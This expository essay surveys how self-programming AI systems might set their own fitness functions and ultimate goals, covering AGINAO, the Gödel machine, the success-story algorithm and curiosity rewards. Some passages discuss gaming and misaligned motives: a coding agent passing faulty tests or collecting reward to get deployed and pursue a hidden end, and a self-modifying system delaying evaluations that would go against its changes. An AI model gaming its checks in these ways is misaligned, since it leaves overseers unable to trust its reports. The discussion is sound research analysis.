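# How a Self-Programming AI Could Set Its Own Global Fitness Function and Ultimate Goals

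## Self-programming systems, and what fitness and ultimate goals mean in them

A self-programming system writes its own programs while it runs. People write the first program and the rules for producing more, and the system writes the rest based on experience. Researchers in artificial general intelligence, which aims to build machines as broadly competent as people, took up the idea because they doubted that programmers could write down in advance everything such a machine would need. A self-programming system can produce far more programs than it can use, so it needs a standard for comparing them. Researchers have not yet settled where that standard should come from or whether the system could set it for itself.

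*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012), the editorial of a journal issue on the subject, gives a working definition of self-programming. It starts from a finite set of primitive actions, which the system can perform without further instruction. A program is a structure of these actions. Self-programming is a process that takes the set and a goal, and returns a program that should satisfy the goal. Designers supply the principles of the process, and the system works out the details at run time. The definition does not specify where the goal comes from.

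The definition excludes learning methods that only adjust numbers inside a fixed program, because they compose nothing out of actions. It also excludes tools that turn a specification into code, since the specification already contains everything the code will do. Goertzel, in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, doubts that the line can be so sharp. One system might have ten mental processes built into its architecture, while another holds the same ten as content on top of a bare operating layer. An identical improvement to one of the ten would be self-programming in the first system and ordinary learning in the second. Goertzel therefore treats self-programming as a matter of degree, equal to the amount a system learns about one of its features multiplied by how well changes in that feature predict changes in the system's intelligence. This approach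 works across architectures, but it requires a measure of the whole system's intelligence, which is already close to a global fitness function.

### Three levels

Thórisson and colleagues distinguish three levels of self-programming by how deeply it changes the system. A wheeled robot might have a set A of three actions: drive forward one step, turn left 90 degrees, and turn right 90 degrees. Its goal is to stand on a charging plate.

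At level one, the system writes programs using only A. The robot has learned that the plate lies two steps ahead and one to the left, so it writes "forward, forward, left, forward".

At level two, the system also makes new primitive actions. The robot runs one wheel slower than the other and moves in a smooth curve, which no sequence of straight steps and right-angle turns could produce. It adds "curve left" to A, and later programs use it like any other action.

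At level three, the system changes the principles by which it composes programs and makes primitives. Suppose the designers' rule was to try sequences in order of length and keep the first that reaches the plate. The robot replaces this rule with one that starts from yesterday's program, changes one step, and keeps the change if the trip drains less battery. The robot now searches differently, and it also compares programs by battery use instead of only checking whether they reach the plate. A level-three system can therefore rewrite the standard by which it judges its programs.

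### Where the regress stops

Some program had to determine that the robot's new rule was better than the old one. If the robot also wrote that program, another program guided the writing. Thórisson and colleagues hold that this regress has to stop at some level. They also say that adding levels makes the system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse.

Skaba (2018), in *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine*, which first appeared in the same 2012 journal issue, reaches a similar view from engineering. AGINAO is a control program for a humanoid robot. Its self-written code can loop forever or attempt illegal instructions, so a restricted, handcrafted core has to run underneath. Yet Skaba sees nothing to stop a future system from learning and rewriting its own core. The two claims are compatible because a system might replace all its parts one at a time, but at each step it would need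 a standard already in force to prefer the new part.

Recent agents built on language models show where designers stop the regress in practice. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part of an agent that does tasks and the part that modifies the agent into a single editable program, so that the modifying part can modify itself. They did this because adding a separate supervisor for the modifying part would only move the problem up a level. Compared with freezing the modifying part, making it editable raised the best agents' median test score from 0.0 to 0.710 at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and from 0.213 to 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated robot, though part of the gain on papers came from learning to answer in the required format. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the procedure that scored them or the one that chose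 which of them would have successors. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) added another editable part, a model that predicts what a change will do before the system runs a full test. Their version beat Hyperagents in all four domains they tried.

Thórisson and colleagues do not expect such gains to come automatically. They warn that a system able to program itself starts out worse off than ordinary software because it has more ways to go wrong. Without powerful guiding principles, it will reach its goal no faster than any other program, and quite possibly more slowly. They still favour self-programming because they think a hand-built system is likely to fail when its surroundings change in ways its builders did not foresee.

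Experiments support this warning. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the workflow of an agent that handles airline, retail and telecom requests, using the agent's failures on hard tasks as feedback. After unrestricted rewriting, the agent solved 41.8% of simple tasks and 23.9% of hard ones. When the researchers tied each rewrite to the original workflow's objectives and output rules, it solved 52.8% of simple tasks and 33.4% of hard ones. The unrestricted rewrites had kept adding checks that were each a sensible repair for some failure but together made the workflow reject valid actions.

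*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated trading tasks to compare eight methods by which agents update their own memories or written skills. When test conditions shifted away from training conditions, four of the eight did worse than an agent that never updated. The agents generated updates that would have helped considerably, but they were weak at evaluating and selecting them. This finding is relevant to self-programming systems, though the comparison is not exact because memories and written skills are looser than programs in the 2012 sense.

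### Four ways to represent a goal

Existing approaches give the goal different forms, and Thórisson and colleagues sort these into four.

In state-space search, the goal is a state to reach, and the search looks for a path to it from a starting state. For the robot, the goal state is being on the plate.

In both reinforcement learning and genetic programming, the goal is a value to optimise. A reinforcement learning system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take, while genetic programming breeds new programs from the best performers so far. With either method, the robot's goal might be to maximise its average charge over a week.

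Rule-based and reasoning systems treat a goal as a statement to make true, such as "the battery is full before dark". Such a system can hold many goals at once and derive others from them, and in some designs a derived goal can remain after the original is gone.

Inductive logic programming, which infers programs from examples, treats the goal as a function to approximate. Someone labels past situations "go and charge" or "carry on", and the robot searches for a program that reproduces the labels.

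The form of a goal matters when a system has to compare two programs. A state goal separates programs that reach the state from those that don't, but it can't rank two programs that both reach it. A value can rank all of them, though there is usually no point at which the goal is fully met. More charge, for example, is always better than less. A global fitness function is a value goal for the whole system. According to Thórisson and colleagues, the methods that use values take all their goals as given or innate.

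### Intention, fitness, reward, utility and ultimate goal

Writers on AI often use one word, usually "goal" or "reward", for five different things. We can distinguish them using the example of a simulation of animals in an orchard. The simulation's programmer lets the animals that leave the most offspring populate the next generation.

| Term | Meaning | In the simulated animal |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | What the builder wants from the system | A healthy animal |
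| Global fitness function | The single standard by which a whole system counts as better or worse | Number of offspring |
| Reward | A number that arrives at each step and drives learning | 1 for a sweet taste, otherwise 0 |
| Utility function | A rule that values whole histories or states and guides choice | Sweet food in a planned day, minus a charge for distance walked |
| Ultimate goal | What the system pursues for its own sake | Eating sweet food |

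While ripe fruit is the only sweet thing in the orchard, the animal's reward, utility, fitness and ultimate goal roughly agree with one another and with the programmer's intention. If saccharin pellets are scattered under the trees, the animal can eat its fill of sweet food, with high reward and utility, and still starve without offspring. Fitness can also differ from intention, as when a strain breeds early and dies exhausted, leaving many offspring but not doing what the programmer wanted. A lever that triggers the taste signal without food would separate reward from the ultimate goal, because an animal that pursues the signal has every reason to press it and an animal that pursues sweet food has none. Utility is more specific than the ultimate goal, because two animals can both live for sweet food and still differ in how far they will walk for it.

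For a wild animal, the designer's row is empty because natural selection has no intentions. The animal's utility function is often just a description that an observer fits to its choices.

In an artificial system, the gap between intention and reward exists from the start. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) models the designer's purpose as a preference over histories of what the designer observes. The designer may observe more than the learning agent does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the designer's true preferences are too complex to codify exactly. The agent therefore optimises a measurable stand-in, or proxy, which the designer might infer from a person's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours.

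Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, worked out the relation between fitness and reward. Fix a learning agent and a range of environments, and pick a reward function $r$. The agent lives in one of the environments and learns from $r$, which produces a history $h$. The fitness function $F$ then gives that entire history a single score. The best reward function is the one with the highest expected score:

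$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}[F(h)]$$

The formula does not require the best reward function to resemble the fitness function, and in their experiments it did not. In one, an agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each time step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking itself added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, so it penalised thirst, which the fitness function ignored. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, as some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agents neglected to eat. With unlimited experience, the learning method would in principle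 find the best behaviour for its reward. The thirst penalty probably helps because a lifetime is short, and the penalty directs the agent to water before it has learned that it must drink to be able to eat.

The same division still appears in current engineering. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) defines its problem as finding the reward function that, when used to train an agent, produces the highest score on a separate fitness function.

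Training on a reward rules out some ultimate goals but leaves several possible, so knowing the reward still does not reveal the ultimate goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing an automatic rater. Different motivations could produce equally well-rewarded behaviour. The agent might pursue reward itself, or it might want some distant end and collect reward so that it gets deployed and can pursue that end. It might also have several narrow drives that together happen to cover the training tasks. An agent that wanted only what its developers intended could earn less reward than any of these, because passing a faulty test also earns reward.

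### The two questions AGINAO left open

These distinctions pose a practical problem in Skaba's robot system, AGINAO. The system assembles tiny programs by a guided random search, links them into a network, and keeps or deletes them according to their learned value. It rewards a program for the information gained when the program detects a pattern. This reward provides a way to judge the system's parts, but under the heading "Ultimate Goals and Sensory Feedback", Skaba describes the choice of the global fitness function, the standard for the robot as a whole, as still under study. Also under study are how to value the robot's actuators (the motors and other parts through which it acts) and how sensory feedback from its actions should guide learning. Skaba provisionally proposes maximising the average reward over time. This derives the fitness function from the reward, whereas Singh and colleagues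 take the fitness function as given and search for a reward that serves it.

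## Why a global fitness function is hard to choose

Skaba compares two searches, one for a program that factors whole numbers and one for a program that is generally intelligent. If there is a faster way to factor than any mathematicians know, a computer could in principle find it by universal search. This method runs every possible program for a short time, starting with the most likely, and keeps doubling the time limits until one succeeds. The search needs no insight into numbers, because success is easy to recognise. If a program splits 8,051 into 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. A careful searcher would also test the program on other numbers and time it, but each check would still be quick, and nobody would dispute what counted as a correct answer. Schaul and Schmidhuber describe universal search in *Towards Practical Universal Search* as a method for "quickly verifiable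 problems".

Skaba writes that the fitness function for general intelligence is unknown, or at least less straightforward than for multiplication. Testing would also be slow. Skaba expects a search to produce only a core that would build a mind from experience in a robot's body, not a finished mind with all its memories, and supposes that each candidate core would need about three years to show any reasonable results. AGINAO's search rules cut the number of possible programs of up to seven instructions from more than 10<sup>20</sup> to about 10<sup>8</sup>. A core would be far longer, but testing even 10<sup>8</sup> candidates for three years each would take 300 million robot-years.

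The problem is harder for a system with only one life. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, points out that judging a behaviour by its lifetime reward "consumes the learner's entire life". The learner could test only one program and would have no time left to use the result.

More robots and faster simulators would speed up testing, and Skaba mentions researchers who moved their tests into a simulated world, but researchers would still have to decide what to measure. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argues that no change to a general-purpose system is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area comes with a loss in another. If one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, their ranking depends on how much weight each game gets. To become more intelligent across all possible environments,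 a system would also have to test for abilities above its own level, which Yampolskiy considers an unsolved problem. Factoring avoids both problems because it is a single task and checking an answer is far easier than finding it.

### The protected-or-open argument

These difficulties would matter less if a self-programming system could work out its fitness function for itself as it gained experience. An argument with four premises suggests that it cannot do so from scratch:

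1. A system that rewrites itself needs a standard for accepting or rejecting rewrites.
2. The standard is either protected from rewriting or open to it.
3. If the standard is protected, someone must specify it before knowing what situations the system will meet.
4. If the standard is open, the system judges changes to it by a further standard or by none at all.

If all four hold, the system has three options. It can keep a standard that its designers chose in ignorance, look endlessly for a further standard by which to judge each one, or change its standard for no reason.

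The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) supports the claim that a self-rewriting system needs a standard, concluding that every self-improvement loop it covers improves against some evaluator. However, many improvements arguably need no global standard. Schmidhuber notes that doubling the speed of one subroutine may be easy to justify without calculating anyone's exact utility. If the subroutine's output stays the same, the change helps the system on almost any view of what it is for. Yampolskiy likewise accepts that comparing successive versions is straightforward while they do the same job.

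But improvements of this kind run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and then runs on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The remaining changes affect what the system does, such as giving up skill at chess for skill at poker, and the system cannot assess them without a standard.

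Even a clear standard may be impossible to apply perfectly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no checking program can give a verdict on every proposed rewrite and accept exactly the real improvements. The proof needs only a simple score, under which a program gets 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0. Someone can write a candidate that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker accepts it, or outputs 1 and halts if the checker rejects it. The candidate is an improvement only if it is rejected, so the checker is wrong either way. Practical systems limit how many proposals they consider and how long they test each one. This restores the guarantees, but only for the limited test, which is a proxy for the real score.

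A system can protect its criterion during an evaluation and still leave it open to revision later. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates the rules by which a system acts, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria by which the system evaluates changes. Koch argues that any definite evaluation needs a criterion that stays stable while the evaluation lasts. The same criterion can be revised afterwards. For example, the wheeled robot that has to reach its charging plate might judge this month's rewrites by how little battery they use. Next month, having found that it keeps arriving after dark, it might add punctuality to the criterion. Every part of the criterion would be open to revision at some time, but the robot would still have a fixed criterion for each evaluation.

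Koch's account removes the need for a permanently protected core. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system must have one, for example in its encoded goals or in the code that verifies changes. Koch's account does not explain what makes a revision of the criterion good. The robot added punctuality because it already counted lateness as a fault, so it was applying some standard before the revision. Koch lists evaluating such revisions among the difficulties that the framework brings out.

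### When the standard is protected

To set a protected standard, designers seem to need foresight they do not have. They can avoid much of this problem by fixing a procedure instead of a list of valued outcomes, so that most of the standard's content comes later. For example, they can instruct a robot to maximise whatever reward it receives. The instruction does not mention stairs, but a person can start rewarding the robot for climbing them when it first encounters some.

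This is a good reply, but it requires someone to issue the right rewards in new situations for as long as the system runs. That person has to judge unfamiliar behaviour, often before its consequences are clear, and so faces Skaba's problem of the missing check on a smaller scale. Designers who automate the rewards to save this labour must specify the rule before they know the situations, which the procedure was supposed to let them avoid.

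A standard fixed in advance can also go wrong in ways that are hard for the agent to notice. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, analyse an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its utility on the evidence at hand. In their example, the agent uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes, and it may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever that increases utility. A polynomial of degree nine can fit any labelling of ten points, including a random one, so a perfect score on ten points is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly. If raising the degree keeps increasing utility and nothing caps it, the agent can lose every general guarantee that it will learn from its data, even though each change raised its utility.

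Wang and colleagues restore the guarantee with two conditions. A change must improve results on separate data by a set margin, and the flexibility of the agent's predictors must stay below a cap that depends on how much data the agent has. Designers can build both conditions into a protected standard if they know about the danger beforehand. The result supports the premise about foresight, but it shows that some of the necessary foresight is general and doesn't require predicting particular situations.

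### When the standard is open

A system with an open standard can use its present standard to judge a replacement, so it needs no further standard and the regress stops. Suppose the robot's standard is its average charge, and one of its rewrites would replace this with distance travelled. The robot predicts that it would have less charge if it pursued distance, so it rejects the rewrite. The premise as stated is therefore too strong, since a standard can govern changes to itself.

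However, an open standard of this kind behaves much like a protected one. The robot may change how it calculates average charge, or adopt another measure that happens to bring in more charge, but it judges every such change by average charge. If average charge was a poor choice at the start, the robot has no way to find that out. Yampolskiy reports a similar worry from de Garis about the structures at the top of a self-improving system, which no higher part can assess.

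Engineers can also let part of the standard change and keep the rest fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets learned evaluators evolve alongside the agents they grade, but a new evaluator replaces the old one only after the two are compared on a fixed set of examples with known answers.

A system might instead change its fitness function at random, without any standard for judging the changes. Random changes could produce a better function, but the system would have no way to recognize the improvement or prevent the next change from undoing it. A process outside the system could keep the good changes and discard the bad ones, but that process would then be supplying the standard.

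A weaker form of the argument therefore holds. A system can revise any part of its fitness function and learn much of the function's content from experience. But any reason it has for a revision depends on a standard it already has, and the first such standard came from somewhere else. Designers can still choose how a system applies its standard to rewrites. Two methods from Schmidhuber's group apply it in opposite ways, one by proof and the other by experience.

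### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a system that rewrites its software only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it. The machine starts with a problem solver, which interacts with its environment and can be any ordinary learning method, and a proof searcher, which looks for provably worthwhile rewrites. A rewrite may replace either program or both.

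The machine's standard is a utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example it is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \middle|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, including all its software, and $Env$ is the state of its surroundings. The reward at step $\tau$ is $r(\tau)$, and $T$ is the last step of the machine's lifetime. The operator $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}$ averages over the ways the surroundings might respond, weighted by their probabilities $\mu$. The machine may have only a set of possibilities that contains $\mu$, not the exact $\mu$.

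The machine needs axioms to prove anything about its own future. They describe the initial software, the utility function, how the hardware carries out each instruction, which inputs count as reward, and what the designers know about the surroundings. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

The proof searcher could list all proofs in order of length, but this would take far too long. Instead it runs short programs that generate proofs, and it divides its time among them according to their initial probabilities. In phase $i$, a program with probability $P$ may run for up to $2^{i}P$ steps, as long as this comes to at least one step. A program with probability 1/8 thus gets 1 step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Each of these programs can write down a candidate rewrite and try to build a proof about it. The search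 succeeds when a proof ends in a statement of the following form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\ Env(t_1)\big]\ >\ u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\ Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is a single bit in the machine's memory, and $t_1$ is a time in the near future. The left side is the expected future reward if the bit is 1 at $t_1$ and the candidate rewrite takes control, while the right side is the reward expected if the bit is 0 and the machine continues unchanged. If the machine has the proof before $t_1$ passes, it sets the bit to 1 and runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the axioms and even the proof searcher.

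A proof of the target theorem shows that switching now is better than waiting for anything the searcher might find later, because the alternative to switching includes continuing to search. This keeps the machine from accepting the first small improvement and missing a larger one. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The same proof covers the later rewrites that this one prepares for, so the machine needs no separate software level to supervise its self-improvement.

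The machine may also rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove the target theorem for that rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would install a function that awards a million points for standing still. The rewritten machine would score highly by the new function, but both sides of the theorem use the present function $u$, and standing still earns little reward under $u$. The machine therefore cannot prove the theorem, and it keeps $u$. It could accept a new utility function that earned more under $u$, for instance because it led to the same choices with less calculation. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a related agent will not choose to modify its utility function, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) examines how such results depend on the way an agent values its future.

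Because a Gödel machine requires proof that a rewrite is useful, it misses useful rewrites when its axioms are too weak to prove their usefulness or it runs out of time. Its proof search may run forever without reaching a verdict, so the machine does not contradict the theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, which concerns checkers that always reach one. Yampolskiy raises a further obstacle from Löb's theorem, by which a sufficiently expressive formal system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. A machine runs into this limit if it tries to rely on the proofs of its rewritten self. Later systems named after the Gödel machine, including the one by Iacob and colleagues, replace proofs with benchmark scores.

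The user supplies the machine's utility function. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) explains that the machine rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is useful according to a "user-defined utility function". The user could replace expected reward with worst-case reward or reward per unit of time, and the machine would work the same way. For a machine set to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns sums of two primes, Schmidhuber suggests a reward of 1 divided by the time taken. For a robot that has to find fuel, the reward is proportional to its lifetime.

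A user who wanted general intelligence would have to define it without the machine's help. Schmidhuber notes that in some uninteresting environments, repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, earns the most reward. In such an environment, a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this would be an improvement by its utility function. To prevent this, the user would need a reward that only an intelligent machine could earn, and Skaba's difficulty was that nobody knows how to write one.

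### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) had earlier described a method that needs no proofs. The system changes itself first and checks the results afterwards. Any learning method can propose the changes. Before each change, the system saves the part it is about to alter so that it can restore it later. From time to time, it evaluates the changes still in force and keeps a change only if reward has come in faster since that change than since the previous surviving one.

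Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k$ be the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. After every evaluation the following must hold:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

If the newest change breaks the chain, the system undoes it and tests the next newest, until the chain holds again or no changes are left.

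Suppose a system changes itself at time 400, when its total reward is 20, and again at time 700, when the total is 55. It evaluates both changes at time 1000, when the total is 100, and again at time 1200, when the total is 110.

| Period | Reward per step, evaluated at time 1000 | Reward per step, evaluated at time 1200 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 100/1000 = 0.100 | 110/1200 = 0.092 |
| Since the change at 400 | 80/600 = 0.133 | 90/800 = 0.1125 |
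| Since the change at 700 | 45/300 = 0.150 | 55/500 = 0.110 |

At time 1000 each rate is higher than the one above it, so both changes survive. The system earns only 10 more in the next 200 steps. At time 1200 the rate since the later change is 0.110, below the 0.1125 since the earlier one, so the system restores the parts it saved at time 700. The earlier change stays because 0.1125 is above the system's lifetime rate of 0.092. In the full algorithm, the evaluation at time 1000 also leaves a time marker for any changes made after it. This example has no such changes, and the system removes the marker at time 1200 because the rate since time 1000 is only 0.05.

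A total of 114 at time 1200 would have preserved the later change, because the rates would have been 0.118 and 0.1175. The narrow margin matters because the calculation cannot show what caused the slump. The change at 700 may have been harmful, or the environment may have become harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this weakness as a consequence of the system living only once. The system has a single observation for each change, the reward per unit of time since then, and it assumes that whatever has looked useful will remain useful until the next evaluation.

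In return, the system never has to start a new life to test a candidate, which eases the problem of Skaba's three-year trials. It also credits a change with its long-term effects. A change that brings no reward directly but speeds up later learning will still show up in the rate, because the rate includes all the reward from later changes.

In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues had an agent find a growing set of goals in a maze, up to seven in all. A search method that carried its experience from one set of goals to the next needed 1.82 million steps in total without the success-story algorithm and 873,000 with it. The algorithm helped by removing changes that fitted an earlier goal too closely. At the end, 996 changes were in force without it and 63 with it. In another experiment, a system that could also change its own instructions for changing itself learned to compute increasingly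 complicated formulas. It made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 survived.

In that second experiment, the system could also influence when the next evaluation took place. The researchers fixed the wait at five rewards, but the count began only when the system ended a round of changes to itself, and its rewritable program determined when that happened. Schmidhuber and colleagues wanted this because nobody can say in advance how long a change will take to prove useful. This control also lets the system put off an evaluation that would go against its latest changes, though only for a while. The system can therefore change part of the standard, the timing of evaluations, but not the comparison of reward rates.

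The researchers chose the reward in both experiments. In the maze, the agent received 1 divided by the length of its path when it reached a goal. In the formula experiment, the system received 1 when its output was within 0.0001 of the correct value. Both checks are quick and indisputable. If the researchers had rewarded collisions with the maze walls, the same algorithm would have kept the changes that made the agent crash more often.

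The Gödel machine and the success-story algorithm therefore both apply a fitness standard, and neither supplies one.

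## Information gain as the ultimate goal

A designer who cannot say what a generally intelligent system should achieve might reward it only for gaining information, as Skaba does with AGINAO. AGINAO's robot gets no reward for completing tasks or pleasing people.

### How AGINAO builds and runs its programs

AGINAO runs on an ordinary computer connected to NAO, a small robot with cameras, microphones, touch sensors and motorised joints. The computer simulates a simple processor with 65 instructions, much like the microprocessors of the early 1980s. AGINAO combines these instructions into programs by guided random search, using about thirty rules to exclude obviously useless code. Skaba calls these programs codelets, and they typically have four to ten instructions.

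The codelets form a hierarchy. At the bottom, fixed units pass on sensor readings, such as the position and colour of a pixel, and at the other end, fixed units drive the actuators. In between, each codelet's output becomes input for others. For example, one codelet might receive the coordinates of a horizontal bar and a vertical bar and check whether they form the letter T. If they do, the codelet reports a match and passes on the letter's coordinates; otherwise, processing on that path stops.

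The system can start a few million of these small runs every second, far more than the processor can finish. AGINAO rations processor time through rules that Skaba calls artificial economics. Every run has a priority, which sets its place in the queue, and a deadline, after which the system drops it. It also has a budget of processor steps, which stops endless loops. A run that finds a match receives extra budget in proportion to the information gained, which it can use to start more runs or create new codelets.

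Each link from one codelet to the next has a value $Q$, which the system updates after a match:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \bar{V} - Q\,]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\bar{V}$ is the average value of the next links, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The system follows valuable links more often and replaces the least valuable ones. It can keep a codelet that receives no reward itself, such as one that converts a colour pixel to grey, because that codelet leads to others that do.

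However, discounting shrinks a reward with every link it crosses, and AGINAO's hierarchy is deep, so a reward for success at the far end would hardly affect the codelets near the sensors. Skaba therefore gives each codelet its own reward.

### The reward for a codelet

Suppose a codelet matches its input with probability $p$. AGINAO estimates $p$ as the share of matches among the codelet's last 1,000 inputs. In information theory, an event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information. A match that happens half the time carries 1 bit, and one that happens an eighth of the time carries 3 bits.

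Rare matches are more informative, but a codelet has to run many times to find one. Skaba (2018), in *Binary Space Partitioning as Intrinsic Reward*, a paper first published in 2012, therefore uses the average information per run. A fraction $p$ of runs produce a match, and the others earn nothing, so the reward is

$$r = -p\log_2 p$$

This is zero when $p = 1$, because a match that always happens carries no information. It also approaches zero as $p$ does, because matches become rare faster than their information grows. The derivative, $-(\ln p + 1)/\ln 2$, is zero at $p = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where the reward reaches its maximum of about 0.53 bits.

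Skaba illustrates the formula with a system that learns to recognise 25 letters. If all the letters are equally likely, the rewards are as follows:

| What the codelet detects | Probability of a match | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One particular letter | 1/25 = 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Any letter except one | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.06 |
| A letter with a vertical bar | 14/25 = 0.56 | 0.47 |
| A letter without a vertical bar | 11/25 = 0.44 | 0.52 |

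The reward for detecting a vertical bar is more than twice the reward for detecting a single letter. Skaba sees this as an advantage, since a feature that many letters share divides the possibilities nearly in half, like a good question in a guessing game. The last two rows show a weakness in this comparison. Both codelets divide the letters the same way, so they provide the same information about which letter is present. Their rewards differ only because AGINAO rewards matches and ignores failures to match.

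The reward also depends on how many steps the system uses. Suppose one codelet matches half its inputs, and a second matches half of what the first passes on. Each receives a reward of 0.5 bits, which Skaba adds to get 1 bit, leaving discounting aside. A single codelet that made both checks would match a quarter of the inputs and receive only 0.5 bits. Skaba argues that separate steps deserve more reward because other codelets can use the intermediate result. But the system can then get more reward by splitting a codelet, even though it still recognises the same pattern. AGINAO limits this by dividing each reward by the codelet's running time, and Skaba reports that splitting codelets did not always help in practice.

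### The global fitness function

The standard for the whole robot is a running total. In *Evaluating Actuators in a Purely Information-Theory Based Reward Model* (2018), Skaba defines it as

$$R_t = r_t + R_{t_0}\,e^{-\rho(t-t_0)}$$

Whenever a codelet earns a reward $r_t$, the system takes the total from the previous update at time $t_0$, reduces it according to the time elapsed, and adds the new reward. The constant $\rho$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. All the system's processes share this total, and the global fitness function is to maximise it. AGINAO also bases the value of its actuators on how the total changes after the robot uses them.

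Skaba calls $R$ the average reward per time step, but the formula gives a decaying sum. If $\rho$ is 1 per second and the system earns 0.5 bits ten times a second, $R$ settles at about 5.25. If the same rewards arrive twenty times a second, $R$ settles at about 10.25, although the average reward is still 0.5 bits. Multiplying $R$ by $\rho$ gives roughly the recent reward per second, so maximising $R$ is close to maximising an average over time. Under either measure, the robot can raise its fitness by finding a place where more codelets match more often.

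### Why noise earns the maximum reward

The codelet reward depends only on how often a codelet matches. Suppose a microphone picks up only steady hiss, with normally distributed readings. A codelet that matches when a reading is at least a third of a standard deviation above the mean will match about 37% of the time. It will earn close to 0.53 bits per run for as long as the hiss lasts, even though its matches don't help the robot predict anything.

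AGINAO's design makes such codelets likely. Skaba expects threshold detectors to be very common, because they are short enough to arise by chance. They also run quickly, so dividing by running time penalizes them little. Skaba observed that codelets with unstable match rates tended to disappear, but steady noise produces a stable match rate. A codelet may not even need a noisy sensor. The early instruction set in Skaba's *Heuristic Search in Program Space for the AGINAO Cognitive Architecture* included an instruction that generates a random number, which a codelet could compare with a threshold.

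Familiar patterns also keep earning rewards. The codelet for vertical bars earns 0.47 bits on the millionth letter, just as it did on the thousandth. This is a reasonable way to decide which codelets to keep, since the robot still needs to recognise vertical bars after learning to do so. But maximising these rewards is a poor goal for the robot as a whole, because it could do that by standing in front of an untuned television.

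### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Other intrinsic rewards depend on what the system already knows. One of the oldest is prediction error, which rewards an agent when it observes something it did not expect. If the agent makes observation $x_t$, takes action $a_t$ and then observes $x_{t+1}$, its reward is

$$r_t = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to the new observation. A familiar pattern now earns little, because the agent predicts it well.

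Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 games and simulations. The agents predicted a compressed description of each image instead of its raw pixels. With one type of description, they scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks scored points and also created complicated new arrangements that were hard to predict. The agents even learned to avoid dying as a derived goal, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. But in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works in games because designers arrange them to keep leading players to something new.

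Prediction error has the same problem with noise as AGINAO's reward. Even a perfect model cannot predict a truly random event, and the agent's expected reward is the entropy of the event, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent cannot stop watching a television that shows random images.

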